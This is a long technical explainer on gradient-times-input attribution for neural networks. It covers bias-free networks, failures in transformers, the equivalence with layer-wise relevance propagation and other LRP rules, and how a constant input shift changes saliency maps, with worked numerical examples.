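The theorem guarantees that the first two rows match, so the comparison with the plain gradient is more informative. Gradient times input did much better than the plain gradient on the two tests that use signs and somewhat better on "keep absolute", but slightly worse on "remove absolute".

Hesse and colleagues didn't run gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet in these tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much the biases harm the method. Integrated gradients did better on the ordinary network than on the bias-free one in all four tests (7.57, 1.67, 25.22 and 11.12), but comparing scores across networks is risky.

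#### Use during training

Hesse and colleagues wanted scores that take little compute, mainly for attribution priors, which steer a network during training by putting penalties on its scores. For example, a prior might penalize reliance on many features at once. Every training step needs new scores, so the computation for integrated gradients quickly adds up.

One test was to predict whether people would survive for ten years from 118 medical attributes, using 200 random training sets of 100 people each. With a prior that favours few features, gradient times input on a bias-free network beat the other methods that need a single gradient. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match it and did slightly better with more. In a separate timing test on ResNet-50, a training step took 1.12 seconds with expected gradients using 32 samples and 0.0086 seconds with gradient times input.

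#### What a bias-free network can't do

In a network without biases, reducing an image's contrast shrinks all the class scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. When Hesse and colleagues multiplied the normalised ImageNet images by factors below one, the bias-free AlexNet's accuracy stayed the same, while the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply.

This is useful for photographs, but it also restricts what a network can learn. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, point out that bias-free ReLU networks can express only positively homogeneous functions. If the sign of a single output decides between two classes, the network must put all points in the same direction from zero into the same class, regardless of distance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a circle-shaped dataset that no bias-free ReLU network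 can fit, however deep.

Networks with two layers also cannot express any odd functions (those for which f(−x) = −f(x)) except linear ones. Deeper networks can express some nonlinear odd functions, so this particular limit has little bearing on a network like VGG16.

Hesse and colleagues note that their method works only for certain architectures and that the model's output for an all-zero input is always zero, which may be a problem for some tasks. They can't guarantee that removing the biases will be harmless elsewhere, so they recommend testing this first. They also note that the baseline is still zero, so the method tends to underrate features with values close to zero.

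### Why the sum fails in transformers

In transformers, the networks behind large language models and many recent image classifiers, the scores don't add up to the output even when the model has no biases. Golden (2025) notes in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* that many open-weight language models use linear layers without biases. But when he multiplied the ordinary gradients of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 by the input embeddings, the result didn't reproduce the models' outputs.

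Homogeneity explains much of the failure. For a function of degree k, differentiating f(αx) = αᵏ · f(x) at α = 1 shows that the scores add up to k · f(x). Transformers contain parts for which k isn't 1:

- Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged, so its degree is close to 0 and the scores nearly cancel out. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the total passing back through this layer shrinks by a factor of ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
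- Some layers multiply two branches of the network together. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that if each branch satisfies the input-plus-bias identity, the contributions to their product add up to twice the output.

Attention layers, which take weighted averages across words or image patches, cause trouble as well, because the weights themselves depend on the input.

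Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the output and the sum of the scores for seven vision transformers on 100 ImageNet images. The average gap was 8.3 for gradient times input and 11.0 for FullGrad, so including the biases didn't reduce it. Integrated gradients with 50 steps and a zero baseline had a gap of 6.2, although in theory it should have none. They attribute this to numerical instability and prove that no fixed number of steps can rule it out.

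The remedy is to treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants when computing the gradient, and to do something similar for the gates and products. The model's predictions don't change. With these corrections, the gap for FullGrad fell to 0.0. Golden used a similar procedure on the language models and reproduced their output embeddings with a relative error of about one in a million. But the corrected gradient works only at the exact input where he computed it. It doesn't predict what the model would do with a slightly different input, so it no longer measures sensitivity.

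Scores can also identify important pixels without adding up exactly to the model's output. Mehri and colleagues removed one correction at a time from a FullGrad variant on the vision transformer EVA2-S and tested how well the scores identified the pixels behind the prediction. Leaving out the biases lowered the result from 71.7 to 71.5, while leaving layer normalisation uncorrected lowered it to 49.9.

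## When is it the same as layer-wise relevance propagation?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is another way to divide a network's output among its input features. It starts with the class score, which LRP papers call relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron splits the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed into it, and the amounts that reach the input features are their scores. The basic rule for splitting relevance contains no derivatives, but for a common type of network it gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input.

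According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, the institute's explainable AI group introduced the method in 2015 with collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo. Its guiding principle is conservation, meaning each layer passes on as much relevance as it receives. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which enters and leaves every junction of a circuit in equal amounts.

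### The basic rule and the epsilon rule

Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron j computes the sum

zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ

where bⱼ is its bias, and then applies its activation function to get aⱼ. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides neuron j's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to what each input adds to zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

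The sum over j collects what neuron i receives from all the neurons it feeds.

The fraction can become very large if positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

LRP-0 is the limit of this rule as ε goes to zero.

### One network worked both ways

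Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

For x = (1, 2), the hidden neurons output 3 and 1, so y = 5. Both ReLUs are active, so the gradient is 2 · 1 − 3 = −1 for x₁ and 2 · 1 + 1 = 3 for x₂. Multiplying by the inputs gives scores of −1 and 6.

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. h₁ added 6 to y and h₂ added −1, so those are their relevances. The inputs added 1 and 2 to h₁'s sum of 3, so they get a third and two thirds of h₁'s relevance. The inputs added 3 and −2 to h₂'s sum of 1, so they get 3 times and −2 times h₂'s relevance.

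| Relevance from | To x₁ | To x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ (relevance 6) | 2 | 4 |
| h₂ (relevance −1) | −3 | 2 |
| Total | −1 | 6 |

The totals match gradient times input because the activations cancel. For example, the neuron h₁ has a relevance of 6, which is its activation, 3, times its outgoing weight, 2. The rule then divides this relevance by 3, which leaves only the weight.

### The proof

Shrikumar and colleagues proved the equivalence in 2016 by showing that the activations of the intermediate layers cancel. Kindermans and colleagues proved it in the same year by induction over the layers. The claim is that for every neuron i in every layer,

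Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ

In the input layer, aᵢ is xᵢ, so the right side is gradient times input.

At the output, the relevance is f(x) and the derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for every neuron j in some layer. LRP-0 then gives the layer below

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU, aⱼ / zⱼ is 1 if zⱼ is positive and 0 if zⱼ is negative, which matches the ReLU's derivative. By the chain rule, the sum therefore equals ∂f/∂aᵢ, so the claim also holds for the layer below, and so on down to the input.

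The same argument applies to max-pooling. LRP assigns all of a pooling neuron's relevance to its largest input, and the derivative of the neuron's output is 1 for that input and 0 for the others.

### Where the proof uses each condition

#### Biases in the denominator

The ratio aⱼ / zⱼ is 1 for an active ReLU only if zⱼ includes the bias. For example, the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) outputs 5 at x = (3, 2). If the denominator includes the bias, LRP-0 gives scores of 6/5 · 5 = 6 and −2/5 · 5 = −2, the same as gradient times input. Without the bias, the denominator is 4 and the scores are 7.5 and −2.5. These add up to the full output because the rule splits the bias's contribution between the inputs.

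Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, mention both of these options and a third, which divides the bias's part equally among the inputs. In the example, that would give 6.5 and −1.5. Their own method treats a bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. The relevance this neuron receives counts toward the total, so relevance is conserved even though the inputs don't get all of it.

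The proof also covers this extra neuron, so its relevance is bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ, which is the bias contribution in Srinivas and Fleuret's identity. LRP's conservation and their identity are therefore the same equation for a ReLU network, and a map of the input scores leaves out the bias contributions in both.

Leaving the bias out of the denominator has another cost. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, recall that LRP can violate implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. These two networks compute the same function:

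ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x = (3, 1), both networks output 1. If the denominators exclude the biases, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. If the denominators include them, both networks get (3, −1). This agreement follows from the proof, because the gradient depends only on the function, not on how a network computes it.

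#### Epsilon going to zero

With a non-zero ε, each neuron passes on only |z| / (|z| + ε) of what it would pass on under LRP-0. If ε is 0.1, a neuron with z = 10 passes on 99% and a neuron with z = 0.1 passes on half.

Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024) deliberately use a non-zero ε in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, where they train one network to reproduce another's explanations. The ε absorbs relevance that would otherwise go to weakly activated neurons, which makes the map less noisy. They warn that too large a value can harm the explanation of important features.

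If ε is only there to avoid dividing by a number near zero, gradient times input makes it unnecessary, because the method computes the limit without any division.

#### The starting score

The proof starts from f(x) with a derivative of 1, so f must be the score before a final softmax or sigmoid. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. Layer-wise relevance propagation would then have to divide a relevance of 0.5 by 0.

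### What the equivalence implies

On a ReLU network, LRP-0 produces the same map as gradient times input, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right. The match follows from algebra and holds for any such network and any input where the gradient exists, though the online notes *Layer wise relevance propagation* present it as an empirical finding.

LRP-0 therefore shares the faults of gradient times input. It gives no relevance to a black pixel coded as zero, and it gives the input of ReLU(x − 10) a score of 10.01 when the output is 0.01. Its maps also get their sharp outlines from the image.

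The two-layer network above shows another fault that the two methods share. Both give x₁ a score of −1, which suggests that the output would rise from 5 to 6 if x₁ were zero. But setting x₁ to zero makes h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the output falls to 4. Both methods get the sign wrong because they treat h₂ as active throughout this change, although its ReLU switches off before x₁ reaches zero. Passing the relevance back layer by layer doesn't help, since every step uses only activations from the original input.

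### Other activation functions

Ancona and colleagues extended the proof to other activation functions. The proof used the ReLU only to replace aⱼ / zⱼ with a derivative. The rest of the argument holds without that step, so LRP-0 is the input times a modified gradient. This gradient follows the ordinary chain rule, except that each activation function φ contributes φ(z)/z instead of its derivative φ′(z).

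The table compares the two quantities at z = 2 and close to zero.

| Activation function | φ(z)/z at z = 2 | φ′(z) at z = 2 | φ(z)/z at z = 0.01 | φ′(z) at z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.44 | 0.10 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 1.06 | 0.88 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

Tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Since tanh(0) = 0, the ratio tanh(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 the curve is nearly flat, so the derivative is small, but the average slope is larger because it includes the steeper rise near zero. LRP-0 uses this average slope where gradient times input uses the derivative, so it understates a saturated neuron's contribution less.

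The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, outputs about 0.69, so the ratio of output to input z is no longer an average slope. Its size grows without limit as z approaches zero. For the sigmoid, it also jumps from about 50 to about −50 when z moves from 0.01 to −0.01. In the digit classifiers that Ancona and colleagues tested, the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps with either function. They suspect these huge ratios are the reason, since the scores were concentrated on a few pixels.

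Shrikumar and colleagues state the equivalence for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is slightly too broad. The function min(z, 1) is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its ratio φ(z)/z is 0.5 and its derivative is 0. The two match everywhere only if φ(z) = z · φ′(z), which means the function must be a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. ReLU and leaky ReLU satisfy this.

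### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and her co-authors proposed instead of gradient times input, also fits into this form. Its Rescale rule runs the network on both the actual input x and a reference input x̄. If z̄ is the sum that a neuron computes for the reference, the activation function contributes

(φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

This is the average slope between the two sums, whether or not φ(0) is zero. The method multiplies the resulting modified gradient by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ.

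DeepLIFT gives the same scores as LRP-0 if the reference is zero, the network has no biases and φ(0) = 0. Every neuron's sum for the reference is then zero, and the expression above reduces to φ(z)/z. If all the activation functions are also ReLUs, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as gradient times input.

With biases, the reference sums are usually not zero, and the methods can give different scores. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01 with a reference of 0, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give a score of 0.01, while LRP-0 gives 10.01.

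The Rescale rule can fail when a network multiplies two neurons. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At x = (2, 3) the output is 1 · 3 = 3. With a reference of zero, the average slopes of the two ReLUs are 0.5 and 1. If we use the product's ordinary derivatives, the score for x₁ is 2 · 0.5 · 3 = 3 and the score for x₂ is 3 · 1 · 1 = 3, so the total is 6, twice the output.

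The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a separate rule for products, which would avoid this double counting. When both factors are zero at the reference input, the rule gives each factor half of the product, so the scores in this example would be 1.5 and 1.5.

### LRP rules that give different scores

Many LRP maps don't come from LRP-0, because LRP is a family of rules and users can choose a different one for each layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that the epsilon rule works well for language, while rules that favour positive contributions suit the convolutional layers of image classifiers better.

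- The **alpha-beta rule** divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, then weights the two parts by α and −β, where α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance.
- The **gamma rule** increases each positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. This favours positive contributions without ignoring negative ones. At γ = 0 it is LRP-0.
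- The **w-squared rule** divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values, so a zero-valued input can receive relevance. It was meant for input layers whose values have no fixed limits.
- The **bounded-input rule** is for inputs with a lowest and a highest possible value. It measures each contribution from the lowest value if the weight is positive and from the highest if the weight is negative. If these limits move with the data, the rule's scores survive a constant shift.

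The bounded-input rule is commonly used on the first layer for pixels, according to software documentation hosted by JuliaHub. Applied to the darkness detector ReLU(1 − x), this rule can give credit to a black pixel. Because the weight is negative, the rule measures the pixel's contribution relative to white, which gives 1.

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the earlier two-layer network, with x = (1, 2) and y = 5. The w-squared and bounded-input rules apply only to the first layer, with LRP-0 applied to the second. The other rules apply to both layers. The limits for the bounded-input rule are 0 and 3.

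| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (gradient times input) | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.14 | 3.86 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| w-squared | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Bounded-input | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5 |

Except for the epsilon rule, with a deliberately large ε, all the rules conserve the output here. Conservation therefore can't decide between them.

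Four of the rules give x₁ a positive score, which matches the fall in output when x₁ is set to zero. But this doesn't show that they are more accurate in general. For example, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 can't produce a negative score when the output is positive, even for an input that lowers the output.

### What changes in transformers

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 and the chain rule agree at every layer. In a transformer, they disagree at layer normalisation, at attention and wherever the network multiplies two branches. Ali and colleagues found the places where relevance is lost or created by writing gradient times input as a propagation rule of its own. For a layer with inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ, the chain rule gives

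R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

In a linear layer, ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ is a weight, so the gradient-times-input rule is the same as LRP-0. In any other layer, one can compare the total relevance at the layer's input and output, and replace the rule if the totals differ.

#### Layer normalisation

RMSNorm, the version of layer normalisation in Llama models, divides the activations by the square root of their mean square. For activations of 1 and 7, the mean square is 25 and the divisor is 5, so the layer outputs 0.2 and 1.4. If the rest of the network adds them, its output is 1.6.

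| | Activation 1 | Activation 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.168 | −0.168 | 0 |
| Divisor held constant | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The activation of 7 supplies most of the output, but gradient times input gives it a negative score. The score is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since raising the 7 slightly also raises the divisor and the total falls, but it is misleading as a measure of contribution.

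Ali and colleagues hold the divisor constant, which makes the layer linear. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same treatment from a Taylor expansion around zero. They argue that expanding around the actual activations is not meaningful here, because the constant term absorbs almost all the relevance.

#### Attention and gates

An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from different words:

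yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ xᵢ

The layer compares a query vector for one word with a key vector for each word it can attend to, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights pᵢⱼ that add up to one. A change in a word therefore affects the output both through the vector xᵢ and through the weights. Assuming for simplicity that certain averages are zero, Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input changes the total relevance by an amount that depends on the covariance between the scores and the word vectors. They expect this covariance to be non-zero in practice, because the scores are computed from those vectors.

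A gated unit multiplies a signal by a gate, which controls how much of the signal gets through. Gradient times input doubles the total for a gated unit, as it does for any product of two branches.

Ali and colleagues also treat the attention weights as constants. Each attention layer then becomes a linear layer with weights pᵢⱼ, and LRP-0 applies. The equivalent rule for a gated unit holds the gate constant and gives all the relevance to the signal. Researchers had already used this rule for LSTMs, an older type of network with gates.

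### Relevance as a modified gradient times input

None of this requires a separate program for propagating relevance. In PyTorch, a common neural network library, detach() makes automatic differentiation treat a number as a constant. Ali and colleagues apply it to the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation, then compute gradient times input. The backward pass is usually faster than for plain gradient times input because there is less to differentiate.

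In tests by Ali and colleagues, removing the normalisation problem accounted for most of the improvement over the plain product. On one transformer trained to recognise digits, the sums of the plain scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. The sums of the modified scores followed the outputs much more closely. Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences to biases.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that the same approach works for several other rules. For an activation function, it writes the output as

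φ(z) = z · [φ(z)/z]

and treats the part in brackets as a constant. The derivative is then φ(z)/z, which is the replacement that Ancona and colleagues had found. This is well behaved for SiLU, an activation function common in language models. SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, so the ratio is just the sigmoid and stays between 0 and 1.

The paper also gives a modified form of the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. So a rule can differ from plain gradient times input and still be the input times some other gradient.

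#### Relevance for the attention weights

Holding the attention weights constant gives queries and keys no relevance, even though they determine which words the model attends to. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to include them. When an attention weight multiplies a component of a word's vector, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax and divides it equally between query and key.

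The equal split also has a modified-gradient form:

a · b = ½ab + [½ab]

Treating the bracketed half as a constant halves the gradient, so each factor gets half the relevance and the total stays the same.

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses plain gradient times input. If s is the softmax's output and x its input, the derivative ∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) for i = j and −sᵢsⱼ otherwise. Inserting this into the propagation formula gives

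R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

This rule doesn't conserve relevance among the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues defend it by noting that a softmax with N inputs of zero still outputs 1/N for each. They regard this as a hidden bias, which should absorb some relevance as an ordinary bias does. Ali and colleagues had argued for strict conservation.

#### A cost of splitting products

The equal split can make the scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. show this with x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute the product as (x₁x₂)x₃ or x₁(x₂x₃).

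| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Fall in output when the input is zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

If a program treated the whole product as one operation, the rule of Achtibat and colleagues would give each input a score of 8, which would satisfy conservation and treat the inputs alike. The rule's split therefore depends on how the program groups the operations. Gradient times input doesn't depend on the grouping, and its scores match the effect of setting each input to zero, but they add up to three times the output.

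You et al. confirmed the effect on real images using a small attention model with no softmax. Reordering the model's matrix multiplications changed the LRP scores but not the function it computes.

You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with the older rule, which holds the attention weights constant, in BERT on two sets of film reviews. The older rule's scores agreed better with the effect of removing each word. Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could work better in the early ones. They suggest that the softmax causes some of the error, because a linear approximation can miss the large change when a word is removed entirely.

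AttnLRP does better in tests that remove words or pixels in order of their scores, so this doesn't settle which rule is better. In vision transformers, the choice of rule for the linear layers matters more than the treatment of attention. Achtibat and colleagues found that replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule more than doubled the test score of the method with constant attention weights, bringing it close to AttnLRP's.

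#### Recent versions

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) identify another gap in the transformer rules, which also violates conservation. Earlier LRP methods for transformers give no relevance to positional encoding, the information a transformer needs about where each word stands in the sequence.

Researchers now compute the rules in different ways. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that its modified-gradient version of AttnLRP ran almost twice as fast as the original toolbox on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead propagates relevance explicitly through the graph of basic operations that automatic differentiation already builds, which avoids writing a new implementation for every model architecture.

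*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the modified gradient on transformers trained to forecast. It multiplies this gradient by the input for each example, then averages the absolute scores over many examples to get one score per input for the whole model.

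## What happens to the scores when every input is shifted by a constant?

Gradient times input and LRP-0 both multiply by a feature's numerical value, which depends partly on how the data is encoded. One program may store a grey pixel as a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), while another subtracts 1 from each value, giving a range from −1 to 0. A small adjustment to a network gives it identical predictions under both encodings, but its gradient times input scores differ.

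Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built pairs of networks to demonstrate this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, and used the result to argue for input invariance, the requirement that a saliency method respond to input transformations only in the way the model does. This requirement is open to dispute, but the calculation behind it is short and exact.

### The construction

Take a network f₁ whose first-layer neurons each compute a sum z = w·x + b. Add the same vector m to every input in the dataset, so that x becomes x + m. Then replace the bias of each first-layer neuron by

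b′ = b − w·m

and leave the rest of the network alone. In the new network, f₂, the neuron computes

w·(x + m) + b′ = w·x + w·m + b − w·m = w·x + b

This is the sum it had before. The layers above receive the same numbers and have the same weights and biases, so every activation is unchanged and so is the output:

f₂(x + m) = f₁(x)

No retraining is necessary. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that the gradients are equal too. The input values are not, so the score of feature i is now

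(xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

which differs from the old score by mᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The argument applies to any model, not only ReLU networks, because f₂ is equivalent to f₁ with an extra first step that subtracts m, and any model can have such a step. In convolutional networks, changing the biases doesn't always cancel the shift. A filter usually has one bias for all positions in the image, so it can't cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. It also can't fully cancel a uniform shift at the edges if the network pads the image with zeros, because the padding stays at zero while the pixel values shift. Subtracting m before the first layer avoids both problems.

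Many image classifiers already shift their inputs by a constant, because they subtract the average colour from every pixel. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the centred pixel if this subtraction is part of preparing the data, and by the raw pixel if it is part of the model. The predictions and the gradient are the same in both cases, but the resulting maps differ.

### A worked example

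Suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1) and no bias, and the input is (1, 0.5). If we shift both features by −1, the new bias is 0 − (2 · (−1) + (−1) · (−1)) = 1.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Scores | (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Sum of the scores | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The shift changes x₁'s score from more than the whole output to zero, and x₂'s score from negative to positive.

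Both sets of scores accurately estimate what happens when a feature is set to zero. In the shifted encoding, x₁ is already zero, and setting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 1.5 to 1, matching its score of 0.5. But zero in the shifted encoding corresponds to 1 in the original, so the two sets of scores measure different changes.

### Where the difference goes

In the example, the output didn't change, but the sum of the scores fell by 1 and the bias contribution rose by 1. This holds for ReLU networks in general because their input scores and bias contributions add up to the output, an identity from Srinivas and Fleuret.

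Let δⱼ be the derivative of the output with respect to the sum inside first-layer neuron j, and let wⱼ be the neuron's weights. Adding a little to the neuron's bias has the same effect as adding it to the sum, so the derivative with respect to the bias is also δⱼ. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂xᵢ is the sum of wⱼᵢ · δⱼ over all the first-layer neurons. The total of the input scores therefore changes by

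Σᵢ mᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ δⱼ · (wⱼ·m)

and the total of the first-layer bias contributions changes by

Σⱼ δⱼ · (b′ⱼ − bⱼ) = −Σⱼ δⱼ · (wⱼ·m)

The total change in the input scores cancels the total change in the contributions of the first-layer biases. The contributions of biases in higher layers stay the same, because neither those biases nor their gradients have changed. So the shift moves credit between the inputs and the first-layer biases, and a map of the input scores doesn't show the change in the bias contributions.

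As a result, completeness can depend on how the input is encoded. The neuron in the example had no bias at first, so its scores added up to the output until the shift introduced a bias. A shift can also remove a bias, as subtracting 10 from the input did for the neuron ReLU(x − 10).

Shifting the pixel by −1 turns the darkness detector ReLU(1 − x) into ReLU(−x), with white at 0 and black at −1. A black pixel's score changes from 0 to (−1) · (−1) = 1. A white pixel now scores 0 whatever the gradient, because its input is 0.

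Forcing the scores to add up to the output doesn't remove the dependence on the encoding. In the worked example, LRP-0 with the bias left out of the denominator gives scores of (2, −0.5) before the shift and (0, 1.5) after it. Both pairs add up to 1.5, but the credit has moved from one feature to the other.

### The test on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with pixels between 0 and 1, for 10 epochs. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each. (The paper calls the network convolutional, but describes a fully connected one.) They then shifted every pixel by −1 and made a second network by adjusting the first-layer biases. Both networks classified 98.3% of the images correctly. The researchers compared the two networks' saliency maps for the same digits.

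The row of five pixels that crossed a white pen stroke, with gradients from the invented set A, shows how this shift affects the product.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Input, −1 to 0 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Gradient A | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Score, 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.4 | −0.54 | 0 |
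| Score, −1 to 0 | −0.8 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.7 |

In the second encoding, the stroke almost disappears from the map, and each black pixel gets a score equal to its gradient with the sign reversed. Most of an MNIST image is black, so most of the map changes from blank to speckled.

Kindermans and colleagues found that the two networks had identical gradient maps but different gradient times input maps. Guided backpropagation and PatternNet, neither of which multiplies by the input, also gave identical maps for both networks. PatternNet passes the signal back through patterns estimated from the data instead of through the weights. Integrated gradients gave identical maps with some baselines but not with others. PatternAttribution, which derives its baseline from the data, gave identical maps.

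The paper adds that gradients and the two signal methods would fail if the networks had different weights, even if their predictions were identical for every input. Guided backpropagation can fail this way, but the claim is wrong for the plain gradient, which depends only on the function a network computes.

#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP with a zero baseline also failed the test. If the denominator includes the bias, this follows from the equivalence with gradient times input. The formula printed in the paper omits the bias, which makes it a different method in a network with biases, but it still multiplies by the input.

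Both networks have the same activations, and the same weights and biases above the first layer, so LRP assigns each first-layer neuron the same relevance in both networks. The maps diverge only in the last step of the backward pass, when the rule divides that relevance among pixels with different values.

#### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps. Kindermans and colleagues found that it responds to a constant input shift in the same way as the method it averages. Smoothed gradients passed their test of invariance to the shift, but smoothed gradient times input and smoothed LRP failed.

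For a noisy copy x + ε of the input, the score of feature i is (xᵢ + εᵢ) times the gradient at that copy. Shifting the input by m changes the first factor to xᵢ + mᵢ + εᵢ and leaves the gradient unchanged. After averaging over the copies, the scores still differ by mᵢ times the average gradient, so the noise smooths the error but can't remove it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a more general reason, which is that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model and so has the formal properties of a gradient. Multiplying this average by the input therefore makes the scores sensitive to input shifts, just as multiplying an ordinary gradient does. The result doesn't hold for an average of absolute values, because that average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

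In the experiment, the constant shift did not affect the gradient, and multiplying by the input introduced the sensitivity. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) wrongly presents gradient times input as a way to make gradient methods less sensitive to small constant shifts.

### The hand-drawn cat

A shift doesn't have to be the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues used this freedom to make the explanation of a digit show a cat. They drew the cat by hand, treated the drawing as the wanted map s, and chose a digit image x. Then they solved for the shift that would produce the map:

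mᵢ = sᵢ / (∂f/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ

If mᵢ = sᵢ / (∂f/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ, then the shifted input xᵢ + mᵢ equals sᵢ / (∂f/∂xᵢ), and multiplying it by the gradient gives sᵢ. The researchers added the same m to every image and adjusted the biases to keep the network's predictions unchanged.

Without further limits, the map would show only the cat. The researchers therefore clipped each mᵢ to between −0.3 and 0.3, which kept the digit visible. Suppose the wanted score is 0.2 at each of these three pixels:

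| Pixel value | Gradient | Shift from the formula | Shift after clipping | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The black pixel with a large gradient gets exactly the wanted score. The white pixel keeps much of its original score of 0.4, so the digit is still visible. The last pixel's score hardly changes because its gradient is so small. A pixel with a gradient of zero has a score of zero under any shift.

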